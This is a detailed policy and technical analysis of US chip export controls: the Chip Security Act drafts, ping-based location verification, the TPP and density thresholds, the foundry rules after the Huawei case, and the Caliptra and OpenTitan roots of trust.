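A draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, marks changes to the original May text. The original gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require manufacturers to equip chips with mechanisms "that implement location verification". The July draft extended this to a year and added the list of audits, company statements and pings.

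The March 2026 version kept the one-year deadline and the list, but companies no longer had to verify a chip's location, only whether someone had diverted it to a destination of concern. This requires less information, because a company can show that a chip is not in China without revealing which building in Johor it is in.

The March text required such verification "to the maximum extent practicable". In June, Huizenga's amendment replaced that phrase with a requirement consistent with the Secretary's recommendations to Congress. If those recommendations were weak, the requirement could be too, so the law's strength would depend heavily on a study that Commerce had not yet begun.

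The 2025 drafts required Commerce to make licence holders report promptly when they obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been tampered with. The June 2026 text lets Commerce decide whether to require reports, but if it does, companies would have to report whenever they could not confirm that a chip was in order. This much lower threshold prevents a company from complying by learning as little as possible about its chips.

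The 2025 wording directed Commerce to study workload verification, meaning checks on what a chip computes, and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function. Neither is in the June 2026 list of methods to study, although the Secretary may still examine "any other method". The bill is now about where chips are, with almost nothing on what people do with them.

The blogger Laiba Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to the long deadlines and to the word "periodic" in the audit option. Companies that know when inspectors are coming can move incriminating items beforehand, and Rehman points out that nuclear inspectors avoid this by arriving at random or at very short notice. The objection is a good one, because random checks work only if the company cannot prepare. Suppose a company has sold 5% of its chips to smugglers. An inspector who asks to see 45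 chips, chosen at random by serial number, has a 90% chance of finding at least one missing, whether the site has a thousand chips or a hundred thousand. But with a month's notice, the company could borrow the missing chips back or prepare an excuse for each. Nothing in the June text prevents Commerce from requiring surprise visits in the final rule.

### Timing a signed reply

Ping-based location verification does not require a visit. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the round trip takes.

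Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the distance d between the landmark and the chip satisfies

d ≤ 200 × t / 2 = 100t km.

A signed reply after 12 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,200 km of the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore, this rules out mainland China and the island of Hainan, which is roughly 2,000 km away. A reply from Hainan through fibre would take at least 20 milliseconds.

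An owner can easily make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply or routing it through a distant city, but making it seem nearer is much harder. The number is random, so the chip cannot sign it before it arrives. A computer near the landmark cannot answer for the chip, because it does not have the chip's key. It could forward the number to the chip, but the signal would still have to travel the full distance there and back.

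A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is close, but a slow reply proves very little. The reporting rule in the June text suits this kind of evidence. A ping can confirm that a chip is outside China, but if it doesn't, the chip may be in Shenzhen, or it may be outside China with a congested network delaying its reply.

An owner who extracts the key can still answer from anywhere, as O'Gara and colleagues described. Someone who learns the landmark's random numbers in advance could have the distant chip sign them early, then send the stored answers from beside the landmark. Radio signals also travel faster through air than light does through fibre, at about 300 km per millisecond, so a determined smuggler with a chain of microwave relays could keep the chip farther away than the fibre calculation allows. A cautious verifier would use 150t instead of 100t, which turns the 12-millisecond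 reply into a bound of 1,800 km. That still excludes Hainan, but only narrowly.

Honest owners have a different problem, because real delays are longer than the ideal ones. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the bound on the chip's distance from the landmark. Suppose a chip is 800 km from the landmark, but the cable between them is 1,200 km long. The signal spends 12 milliseconds in the cable on the round trip. If routers add 2 milliseconds and the chip takes 3 to sign, the reply arrives after 17 milliseconds, which shows only that the chip is within 1,700 km.

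The verifier could subtract the signing time, but subtracting too much could let a chip pass from outside the permitted area. If the verifier subtracts 3 milliseconds and the chip can sign in 1, the calculated distance limit will be 200 km too small. The verifier can safely subtract only the shortest time in which the hardware could sign. Outsiders can measure how quickly a chip usually signs, but they cannot rule out a faster mode that the maker has left unused. Location checks depend on the implementation in only a few ways, and the verifier can avoid this one by subtracting nothing and building more landmarks.

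Reply times can show that a chip in Singapore is outside China with a comfortable margin, but Hanoi is only about 150 km from the Chinese border. To exclude China, a landmark in Hanoi would need to receive a signed reply within 1.5 milliseconds, assuming signals travel at the speed of light in fibre. Some chips may take longer than that just to sign. Several landmarks can narrow the area, since the chip must lie within the maximum distance calculated from each one. Near a land border, though, an inspector may have to check the chip's location in person.

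### What the reply gives away

The reply contains a random number, a signature and enough information to identify the chip. To check the reply, the landmark needs the matching public key and its certificates, which the maker can publish safely. None of this reveals the circuit's layout or how the firmware works. A maker could add an attestation to the reply to show that nobody has replaced the program that answers pings.

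The reply also contains no direct information about the chip's work, since a chip training a model and an idle chip can return the same message. If the signing program shares a processor with other tasks, a busy chip might answer slightly later than an idle one, so an operator who pinged it constantly might get a rough idea of its activity. Infrequent pings, or a fixed delay before each answer, would remove most of that information, but a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds would add 500 km to the bound.

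The operator does learn about the owner's business. Regular pings show when chips are connected, how many share a site, and when a company moves or expands. For chip makers, a ping is one of the least intrusive checks available, but it reveals more about their customers.

A location check also doesn't show who is using the chip remotely. A Chinese company can rent computing time on a server in Malaysia, and the server will pass every ping because it has not moved. Under the June text, Commerce would study mechanisms that detect whether someone has illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, but the requirement itself covers only diversion.

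### CSET's assessment

CSET's September 2026 study, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the fullest independent assessment of location checks. They compared the available methods for verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. They found pings and physical inspections the most feasible, and pings more robust than other ways of locating a device, inventory software, and inspections by video or post. Video can show the wrong machine, and inventory software reports whatever the owner enters, whereas a ping checks the chip's key and uses the speed of light to limit how far away the chip can be.

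Pings also become cheaper per chip, compared with inspections, as the number of chips grows. An inspector has to travel to every site and return for each repeat check, while a landmark can ping the same chips every day at little extra cost. CSET recommends a central ping system backed by inspections to follow up leads, and calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial."

They are less enthusiastic about what the system would achieve. They think it would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. One problem is how to treat a chip that stops replying, since a smuggler can disconnect it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a maker has exported 100,000 chips, smugglers take 500 of them and disconnect them, and 1% of the rest go quiet in a given month because of faults, storage or building work. The monitor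 would see about 1,500 silent chips, of which only a third would be in the wrong hands. A missing reply should therefore prompt an investigation, but it can't prove that a chip was smuggled.

Investigators could start with cases where many chips stop reporting at once. Chips usually fail one at a time, while smuggled chips are likely to stop reporting a rack at a time and to come from a buyer with a short history. But the smuggled chips would still work in China, since the bill does not require anything that would disable them. The penalty would fall on the seller or the buyer of record, if investigators could still find them.

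CSET proposes that Commerce start by letting each responsible company use its preferred method while the industry tests the alternatives. BIS could later mandate whatever worked best, or leave the choice open. The June text takes a similar approach, which makes sense because a rule written now around one untested protocol might preserve that protocol's mistakes for years. The risk is that the largest company's system becomes the standard before anyone has compared it with another.

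### Who should run the servers

A company that resells a chip may lose track of it, or may prefer not to know where it went. CSET therefore wants one body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be and reporting when it is somewhere else, even after the chip has changed owners several times. That body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. The researchers recommend a BIS-certified third party for the servers.

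NVIDIA knows its chips well and already runs Fleet Intelligence, but it earns money from sales that a strict check might stop. Every problem it reported could lose it a customer and raise questions about its own diligence. A government agency has no sales to protect, but putting one in charge would confirm Beijing's fears about the H20, and buyers in friendlier countries might not want American officials watching their data centres either.

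The chip maker would only have to give a third party its public keys, certificates and a description of the messages. The third party would not need the design, so it could serve NVIDIA, AMD and a new company on the same terms. This would require the makers to agree on a message format or Commerce to choose one. A small chip designer could then use the shared landmarks instead of building its own worldwide network, which would remove one of NVIDIA's advantages.

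The arrangement still requires trust, but in the operator rather than the maker. A corrupt operator could shorten a recorded delay, leak the random numbers, or sell the information it gathers about data centres. Commerce could reduce the risk of falsified delays by having two operators ping the same chip independently, so that a smuggler would have to corrupt both. Leaks are harder to guard against, because each additional operator could also leak information.

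### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, gave a different account to MIT Technology Review that November. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the location requirements. "They never put anything in writing," he said, but they reacted to technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

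Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody else has described the conversations, so his account alone is not conclusive. But he has relevant experience, having worked as a particle physicist and designed several computer chips before entering politics. In May 2025 he told Reuters that much of the tracking technology was already inside NVIDIA's chips, and independent experts that Reuters interviewed agreed.

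The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, adds that working prototypes exist on the H100 and that NVIDIA has called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". If the prototypes work as the group describes, chips already in data centres could answer pings without new hardware. These would include H100s, which Fleet Intelligence's signed checks did not cover at its May release.

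Trade associations reply that the technology must be "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect. The Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, since nobody will deploy the technology worldwide unless required to. Both complaints have some merit. A prototype on a cooperative owner's machine shows that the chip can sign a reply and the server can time it, but not how often correctly located chips in Jakarta or São Paulo would fail the test, or how long a well-funded smuggler would take to extract the key. A trial on several thousand exported chips could measure the false-alarm rate well before a worldwide mandate.

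"Potentially infeasible" is hard to sustain as an objection to the whole bill. The bill accepts audits and company statements as well as pings, and requires only techniques that are feasible when it becomes law. NVIDIA has since weakened the objection further by requiring some foreign cloud companies to report through its own software. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee, Huang said that the company had deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", but that no company could stop smuggling alone. How well location checks would work against people trying to defeat them remains in dispute, and neither the association's statement nor Foster's resolves it.

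The companies may also be thinking about what would come next. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster plans a stricter bill in the new year that would require advanced GPUs to have a valid licence before they could connect. A landmark can only report a chip that fails its check, whereas the licence would give someone the power to keep that chip out of use. A mistake would then shut down an honest owner's data centre instead of prompting a telephone call from BIS.

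### The 2027 defence bill

Congress passes a defence authorisation bill nearly every year, so sponsors of other measures try to attach theirs to it. The House passed its version for fiscal 2027 on 22 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). In November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills being considered for the Senate's version. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first publicly supported a group of chip measures on 3 December.

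Five days later a senior House Republican released the text of a defence bill. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the bill contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips. They do not mention the Chip Security Act, but the requirements have the same purpose. The House could vote that week, but the Senate and the president would still have to approve the bill. The duties in the final law may differ from those in Huizenga's June text.

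The same bill may cover part of what location checks miss. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips. To enforce such a rule, officials would need to know who is using a chip in Malaysia, which they can't learn from a landmark server.

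## US export thresholds: measuring a chip from outside

Location checks would apply only to chips that US export rules cover, and whether a chip is covered depends mainly on its speed. The chip maker compares a few numbers from its published specifications with the limits in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, the government's catalogue of restricted goods. It doesn't have to submit RTL, a layout or firmware. Anyone with the datasheet and the size of the chip can repeat the calculation.

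### Speed and density

The main number is total processing performance (TPP), which measures how much arithmetic a chip could do in a second. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of the computation in a neural network. The formula includes a factor of 2 because datasheets count each step as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the inputs. Chips can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by bit length makes the two rates comparable. If the results still differ, the higher one counts.

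NVIDIA advertises about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the H100. That figure already includes the factor of 2, so the chip's TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. NVIDIA also advertises a figure twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, but it doesn't count under the rule.

The second number is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. The H100's die measures 814 mm², so its density is 15,832 / 814, or about 19.4. A limit on density makes it harder to get around the TPP limit by buying many small, efficient chips. Only silicon with modern "non-planar" transistors counts towards the area, so a maker cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon made with an older process.

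Entry 3A090 combines the two numbers. A data-centre chip falls under it if it meets any row of this table.

| TPP | Performance density | Tier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,800 or more | Any | Upper |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Upper |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Lower |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Lower |

The H100 has more than three times the TPP needed for the upper tier. The H20, which NVIDIA made for China, runs at about 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second on a die of the same size. Its TPP is 2,368 and its density is 2.9, so it meets the criteria in none of the four rows, though its TPP is within 1.3% of the third row's minimum.

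### Designing to a threshold

The first version of the rules, in October 2022, covered fast chips only if they could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, which stayed below that limit but kept the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the test with simpler limits based on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density.

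NVIDIA then designed three chips for the new limits. Their reported specifications put each one just below a different number.

| Chip | TPP | Die area | Density | Limit narrowly avoided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 mm² | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 609 mm² | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 295 mm² | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 |

This was legal, and any rule with a published limit encourages it. The density limit also has the odd effect of favouring a large, partly disabled die over a smaller one that does the same work. If NVIDIA had put the H20's arithmetic on a die smaller than 740 mm², the density would have reached 3.2 and the chip would have needed a licence.

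A more serious weakness is that neither number measures memory speed. To produce each word of an answer, a chip running a language model has to read the model's parameters from memory, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes per second and the H100 3,350, so the permitted H20 could be faster at this work than the banned H100. In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that the H20 would need a licence, and extended the requirement to chips that matched the H20's memory or connection speeds. It lifted the block on sales that July but did not change the published thresholds.

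### The H200 and its laboratory test

Memory bandwidth became a formal limit in January 2026, when the US government eased its policy on selling much faster chips to China. Officials had previously refused such sales by default. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they review applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

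The rule's two examples are NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 15,832, and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, according to 3DTested's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*. The MI325X is much closer to the limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000. BIS seems to have set these thresholds to fit existing products. According to the rule's summary, the new policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so NVIDIA could not design a new chip with a TPP of 20,999 and sell it under this policy.

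The total TPP of a product sent to China also may not exceed half the total shipped to American customers. The exporter must describe how the buyer will screen its own customers, and must list any remote users in China and seven other countries.

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that four figures are no higher than the application states:

- TPP
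- total memory bandwidth
- the speed of the chip's connections to other chips
- the amount of memory in the chip's package

The laboratory needs to test only a sample that it chooses from each batch. It must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. The exporter picks the laboratory, pays it and gives its name to BIS, which can disqualify the laboratory at any time for any reason. The rule does not require anyone to publish the laboratory's name, test programs or results, so outsiders have little basis for judging the tests.

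When it announced the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the tests as verifying "performance and security". But the four measurements the rule names all concern performance, and none would reveal a back door or a weak key.

The tests also have a financial purpose. Factories in Taiwan make these chips, so the United States could have verified them by accrediting a laboratory there. Testing them in America requires shipping them through the country, which the Institute for Security and Technology notes allows the United States to charge a 25% tariff. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) reports that the tariff increase uses the same performance thresholds.

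### What a benchmark can establish

A laboratory can measure a chip's speed by timing it on a large multiplication task. This shows that the chip can run at least that fast, but checking compliance with the rule requires evidence that it cannot run faster than its maker has declared.

TPP is a theoretical peak that real programs rarely reach, so a laboratory test can miss an understated TPP. Suppose a maker declares a TPP of 20,000 for a chip whose true figure is 24,000. If the test program reaches 75% of the peak, the laboratory will measure 18,000 and might pass the chip.

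A better method is to measure the parts of the calculation separately. The H100 has 132 active processing blocks. Each can complete 4,096 8-bit multiply-accumulate steps per clock cycle, and the clock runs at about 1.83 billion cycles a second:

132 × 4,096 × 1.83 billion ≈ 989 trillion steps a second

Multiplying by 2 and by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,830. A laboratory can measure the clock and the steps per cycle with short test programs, without seeing the RTL. These measurements would expose the false declaration in the example above, unless the extra capacity was switched off during the test.

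Disabled capacity is also common in chips whose makers aren't trying to evade the limit. Large dies often have defects, so makers include spare blocks and disable some of them. The H100 and H200 use a die with 144 blocks, 12 of which are disabled. Enabling them all at the same clock speed would raise the H200's TPP to about 17,300, still far below the 21,000 limit. The MI325X has 304 of its 320 blocks active, and enabling the rest would raise its TPP to about 22,000, over the limit. Such an increase is unlikely because makers normally disable blocks permanently and some blocks are defective, but a speed test cannot show whether blocks have been disabled permanently.

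A hidden faster mode hardly matters for the H200, because NVIDIA sells the same product in America, where thousands of customers would notice it. It would matter far more for a chip like the H20, which uses the H100's die with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled. If that limit were reversible, it could hide more than six times the declared speed. Such limits can also fail by accident, as in 2021, when NVIDIA released a driver that removed the cryptocurrency-mining limit on one of its graphics cards. To rule out a reversible limit, a reviewer would need to know how NVIDIA disabled the circuits, which would mean seeing a small part of the design in confidence.

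Testing a larger sample would help to catch a few faster chips mixed into a batch, but it would not help to find a hidden mode that every chip shared.

### Sales since January

The first sales took months. On 24 February a Commerce Department official told Congress that NVIDIA had not yet sold any H200s to China, as Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

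Beijing was also controlling imports of the chips. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had received their first deliveries. The US is thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but each must keep most of them outside mainland China.

Since then, the main doubts have been about the buyers. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. An investigation described in Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* found that two approved buyers had empty offices, unknown addresses and ties to sanctioned military suppliers. A laboratory would not detect such problems even if it measured every chip in the order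 perfectly, because it examines only the chips.

### Chips made for Huawei

In these cases, a well-known company sells the finished chip and publishes a datasheet for it. A foundry, which makes chips that other companies design, often has much less information. It has to decide whether an order is legal before the chip exists, and a dishonest customer will understate the chip's speed.

TSMC, the largest foundry, had this problem with Huawei, which US rules had barred from using TSMC's factories since 2020. In October 2024, researchers took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a computing die that TSMC had made. According to a 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, TSMC had made nearly three million of these dies for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm. Sophgo ordered them as its own products, then passed them to Huawei. CSIS's *The Architecture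 of AI Leadership* gives a lower figure, putting the number of chips Huawei allegedly obtained through front companies at more than two million. TSMC has since faced a possible penalty of $1 billion.

BIS had already told foundries that a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (the fast stacked memory used in most AI chips) was a warning sign. It later acknowledged that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the limits. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it with more dies or memory, in which case the foundry would ship only the bare die and never see the finished product.

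### The foundry rule

BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule that requires foundries to presume that any logic chip they make on a "16/14 nanometer" or finer process, or with non-planar transistors, belongs in the upper tier of 3A090 and is meant for data centres. The presumption covers the processors in most new phones and laptops as well as AI chips. A customer's word is enough to rebut it only if BIS accepts that customer.

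A foundry may rely on an approved designer's own statement of its chip's TPP and density. BIS initially approved 33 companies, including NVIDIA, AMD, Apple and Google's parent, Alphabet. Designers based in Taiwan or certain allied countries can also qualify as "authorized" if they have no Chinese parent. In return, the foundry reports to BIS every quarter on who these authorized designers are, which of the chips it makes for them fall under the upper tier, and how many it has sold.

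If the designer doesn't qualify, a trusted company can count the transistors in the finished package. That company can be the foundry, if it does the packaging itself outside China and other restricted countries, or one of 24 packaging companies that BIS approved. The presumption no longer applies if the total is below 30 billion. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, though the rule gives no figure for 2028.

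The foundry can calculate an upper limit on a chip's transistor count, without counting them individually, by multiplying the area of the die by the most transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. If a process can fit 100 million per square millimetre, a 250 mm² die cannot contain more than 25 billion and passes immediately. Real chips are less dense, so the method overestimates the count. In a close case, the company can run standard software on the layout file for a better estimate.

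The rule relies on this rough measure partly because a foundry's contract may protect trade secrets by forbidding the foundry from analysing the layout to learn what the chip does. BIS adds that judging a chip's speed from its layout is difficult. It chose the manufacturing process as one test because that is "immediately verifiable by the foundry".

| Party | What it learns | What it takes on trust |
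| --- | --- | --- |
| Foundry | Process, die area, the layout it already holds | The speed stated by an accepted designer, the count by an outside packaging company |
| Packaging company | Number and size of the dies, whether there is high-bandwidth memory | The foundry's figure for transistor density |
| BIS | The designer's identity and ownership, reported products and quantities | The transistor count, the designer's stated speed |

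BIS can apply the export thresholds without seeing a chip's RTL, the code that describes its design. It learns more about companies than about their circuits, and for an approved designer such as NVIDIA, the system relies on the company's reputation and the threat of penalties.

This favours established firms. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) drew up its first list, it considered whether a company had a long history of buying advanced chips, which a start-up cannot have. A small Japanese or Taiwanese designer can use authorized status for now without applying for full approval. *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (BIS, 2026) moved the cut-off for this from 13 April to 31 December 2026. After that, a designer must have applied for full approval, and its authorized status lasts only 180 days from the application. Kevin Wolf,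 a former head of export administration at BIS, told S&P Global that the extension preserved the status quo for designers in allied countries. But a new company could still lose its status if BIS is slow to process its application.

### The gap below 30 billion transistors

The rule would make Sophgo's order harder to repeat. Chinese chip designers cannot gain approved or authorized status, so a trusted company would have to package their chips and count the transistors. Without a licence, Huawei could no longer collect bare dies from a front company and package them itself.

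The House committee calls the transistor exception "a fundamental flaw" because a Chinese company could stay under the ceiling and still obtain chips that exceed the speed limits. The H100's figures support this. It has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,832. A chip with 30 billion transistors and the same amount of arithmetic per transistor would have a TPP of about 5,900, well above the upper-tier limit of 4,800. Its density would also be far above the limit. The chip would still legally need a licence, but the foundry would not have to presume so, and the customer could lie about its speed.

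The committee wants BIS to abolish the exceptions for chips with fewer transistors or no high-bandwidth memory, and to vet designers faster. These changes would close the gap but considerably hinder ordinary trade. Xiaomi's XRING O1, a phone processor made by TSMC, has 19 billion transistors and currently fits under the ceiling. Without the exception, TSMC would have to treat it as a data-centre AI chip. A narrower remedy would be to let the foundry analyse the layout of any chip from an unapproved designer if its transistor count comes within, say, a third of the ceiling, regardless of the contract. The foundry already has the layout file, and large arrays of identical multiplication circuits are hard to disguise in it.

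Front companies are harder to deal with, because the physical tests don't show who owns the customer. A front company in Taiwan with a concealed Chinese parent could claim authorized status and state a false TPP. The foundry has to complete a questionnaire about each authorized designer, including whether the business is genuine and appears on a sanctions list, and must investigate any suspicious answer. TSMC would rely on company registers and its own enquiries, and a well-prepared front company would have tried to make sure it passed those checks.

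## Caliptra and OpenTitan: an open security block inside a closed chip

A datasheet is enough to classify a chip under export thresholds, but attestation and location checks rely on the chip's root of trust, the small part that holds its secret key and checks its firmware at start-up. NVIDIA keeps this part of the H100 secret, but the OpenTitan and Caliptra projects each publish a root of trust as RTL and firmware source code. Anyone may read and copy these designs, and a company can build one into its chip while keeping the rest of the chip secret.

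The published part can be very small. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Azure blog, puts the complete Caliptra subsystem at 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of them for cryptography and for storing and moving keys. At four transistors a gate, that is about 6.6 million transistors, not counting memory, or less than one ten-thousandth of the H100's 80 billion. None of this circuitry does AI arithmetic, so a chip maker could publish all of it without helping a rival build a faster chip.

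### Who runs the projects

Google and lowRISC, a non-profit engineering company in Cambridge, England, announced OpenTitan in 2019. lowRISC manages the project, and its partners have included Western Digital, Seagate and the Taiwanese chip maker Nuvoton. The Apache 2.0 licence lets a company use and change the design without paying or publishing its changes.

OpenTitan's first design, Earl Grey, is a complete security chip that sits beside other chips on a circuit board. A later design, Darjeeling, is built into a larger chip. According to OpenTitan's datasheet, Darjeeling keeps most of Earl Grey's processing and cryptography, drops connections it no longer needs, and adds a mailbox for exchanging messages with the surrounding chip. Nuvoton began producing Earl Grey chips in 2025, and Google planned to use them in its own products.

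Caliptra's designers meant it from the start to go inside other companies' data-centre chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched it in 2022 through the Open Compute Project (OCP), where data-centre companies share hardware designs. That December, CHIPS Alliance (2022), a Linux Foundation project for open hardware, announced that it would oversee the implementation. Caliptra also uses the Apache 2.0 licence.

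Anyone may contribute to Caliptra, join its meetings or build it into a chip. But CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a conference presentation, explains that a committee of the four founding companies settles major technical issues by a three-quarters vote. A start-up can therefore use the design freely, but it has no vote on the next version and needs a license from the committee to use the Caliptra trademark. If each founder has one vote, three of these large companies could overrule the fourth and change what is required by a rule that specifies "the current version of Caliptra", so a government would do better to name a fixed version.

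Big customers may spread the design faster than any regulator could. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, based on conversations with engineers at the 2022 launch, reported that Microsoft and Google seemed certain to require a Caliptra-based root of trust in every processor, network chip and storage controller they bought for their data centres.

Version 1.0 followed in 2024. CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced the RTL for version 2.1 on 15 October 2025, and CHIPS Alliance (2026) listed talks on version 2.2 for an OCP conference a year later. One talk covered lowRISC's work with Google and Microsoft to improve the testing of Caliptra's circuits.

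It is harder to establish which products contain Caliptra. Axiado offers version 1.0 as an option in its server control chips. In *Caliptra @ OCP Global Summit 2024* (2024), CHIPS Alliance congratulated several companies on integrating version 1, and Bryankel reports "broad adoption" but names no products. NVIDIA is a founder of Caliptra, but its AI chips don't necessarily use the design. The H100 cannot use it, because that chip went on sale before version 1.0 was finished.

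### What Caliptra does at start-up

The simplest arrangement is passive mode, in which the surrounding chip runs its own start-up program and Caliptra keeps the records. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the main specification, sets out the sequence:

1. The chip powers up and starts Caliptra's small processor alongside its own.
2. The chip copies values from its fuses into Caliptra and locks them. They include an encrypted secret unique to that chip, a fingerprint of the maker's public keys, and the oldest firmware version Caliptra may run.
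3. Caliptra's hardware decrypts the secret, derives the chip's identity key from it, and erases the secret. Software can use the identity key but cannot read it.
4. The chip hands over Caliptra's firmware. Caliptra checks the signatures and the version number, and stops if either is wrong.
5. Each piece of the chip's own firmware takes a fingerprint of the next piece and deposits it with Caliptra before running it.
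6. When a verifier sends a challenge, Caliptra signs it with a key tied to the deposited fingerprints.

The verifier then follows the certificates and compares the fingerprints with reference measurements, much as it would for an NVIDIA chip. Caliptra also has features that would help a regulator or a suspicious buyer.

The buyer can have a fingerprint of its key stored in the chip's fuses, and Caliptra then accepts only firmware signed by both the maker and the buyer. A Chinese data centre worried about a future shutdown function could use this to block changes to Caliptra's firmware. With Caliptra in passive mode, the data centre could not block changes to the rest of the chip's firmware, but it could tell from the firmware's fingerprints that something had changed.

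Caliptra also keeps a history of updates made while the chip is running. It combines each new fingerprint m with the previous value r of a protected register:

r_new = H(r_old, m)

H is a hash function, so the final value depends on every fingerprint and on their order. A chip that went from version A to B to C ends up with a different value from one that went directly from A to C. The owner supplies a log of the updates, and the verifier repeats the calculation to check whether the log gives the same value. An owner who briefly switched to unapproved firmware could not hide it by switching back. Restarting the chip would clear the register, though, so a verifier would have to send challenges often and at unpredictable times.

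Version 2 added subsystem mode, which gives Caliptra more control. The chip maker's firmware runs on a second small processor, and Caliptra authenticates that firmware before letting it start. The second processor then requests Caliptra's authorisation for the other firmware it loads.

### The boundary with the closed chip

Even a perfect copy of Caliptra depends on what the surrounding chip feeds it. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Integration Specification* lists every wire that crosses the boundary and what the chip maker must guarantee about it. The main inputs are these:

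| Input from the closed chip | What has to be true | Evidence required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clock | It comes from inside the chip | Maker's statement |
| Key for decrypting the fused secret (256 bits) | It reaches only Caliptra, through dedicated wires | Maker's statement |
| The encrypted secret | It comes straight from the fuses, with no way to substitute another | Maker's statement |
| Debugging status | The chip reports debugging whenever it is under way | Maker's statement |
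| Random noise | A suitable source supplies it | Maker's statement |

The specification requires a test on finished silicon for a few rules, such as the one that nobody can read the fuses through a debugging connection on a production chip. For most requirements, the maker's "statement of conformance" is enough. Such a statement suits a cloud company buying from a supplier it can sue, but it gives little assurance to a government that suspects the supplier.

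The firmware fingerprints need the most trust. In passive mode, Caliptra signs whatever fingerprints the chip deposits and cannot check which firmware the chip then runs. A malicious start-up program could deposit the approved fingerprint and load different firmware, and Caliptra would sign the false report with a genuine key. CHIPS Alliance lists this attack in its threat table but leaves the countermeasure entry blank.

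*Caliptra Security Assessment*, by Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues at the security consultancy NCC Group (2023), made a related criticism of the first version. The chip, rather than Caliptra, fetched Caliptra's firmware, so they concluded that the part of the chip that did the fetching was the real starting point for all the measurements. Subsystem mode narrows this gap because Caliptra checks the chip maker's main control firmware itself, but the maker still designs the circuits that are supposed to wait for Caliptra's approval.

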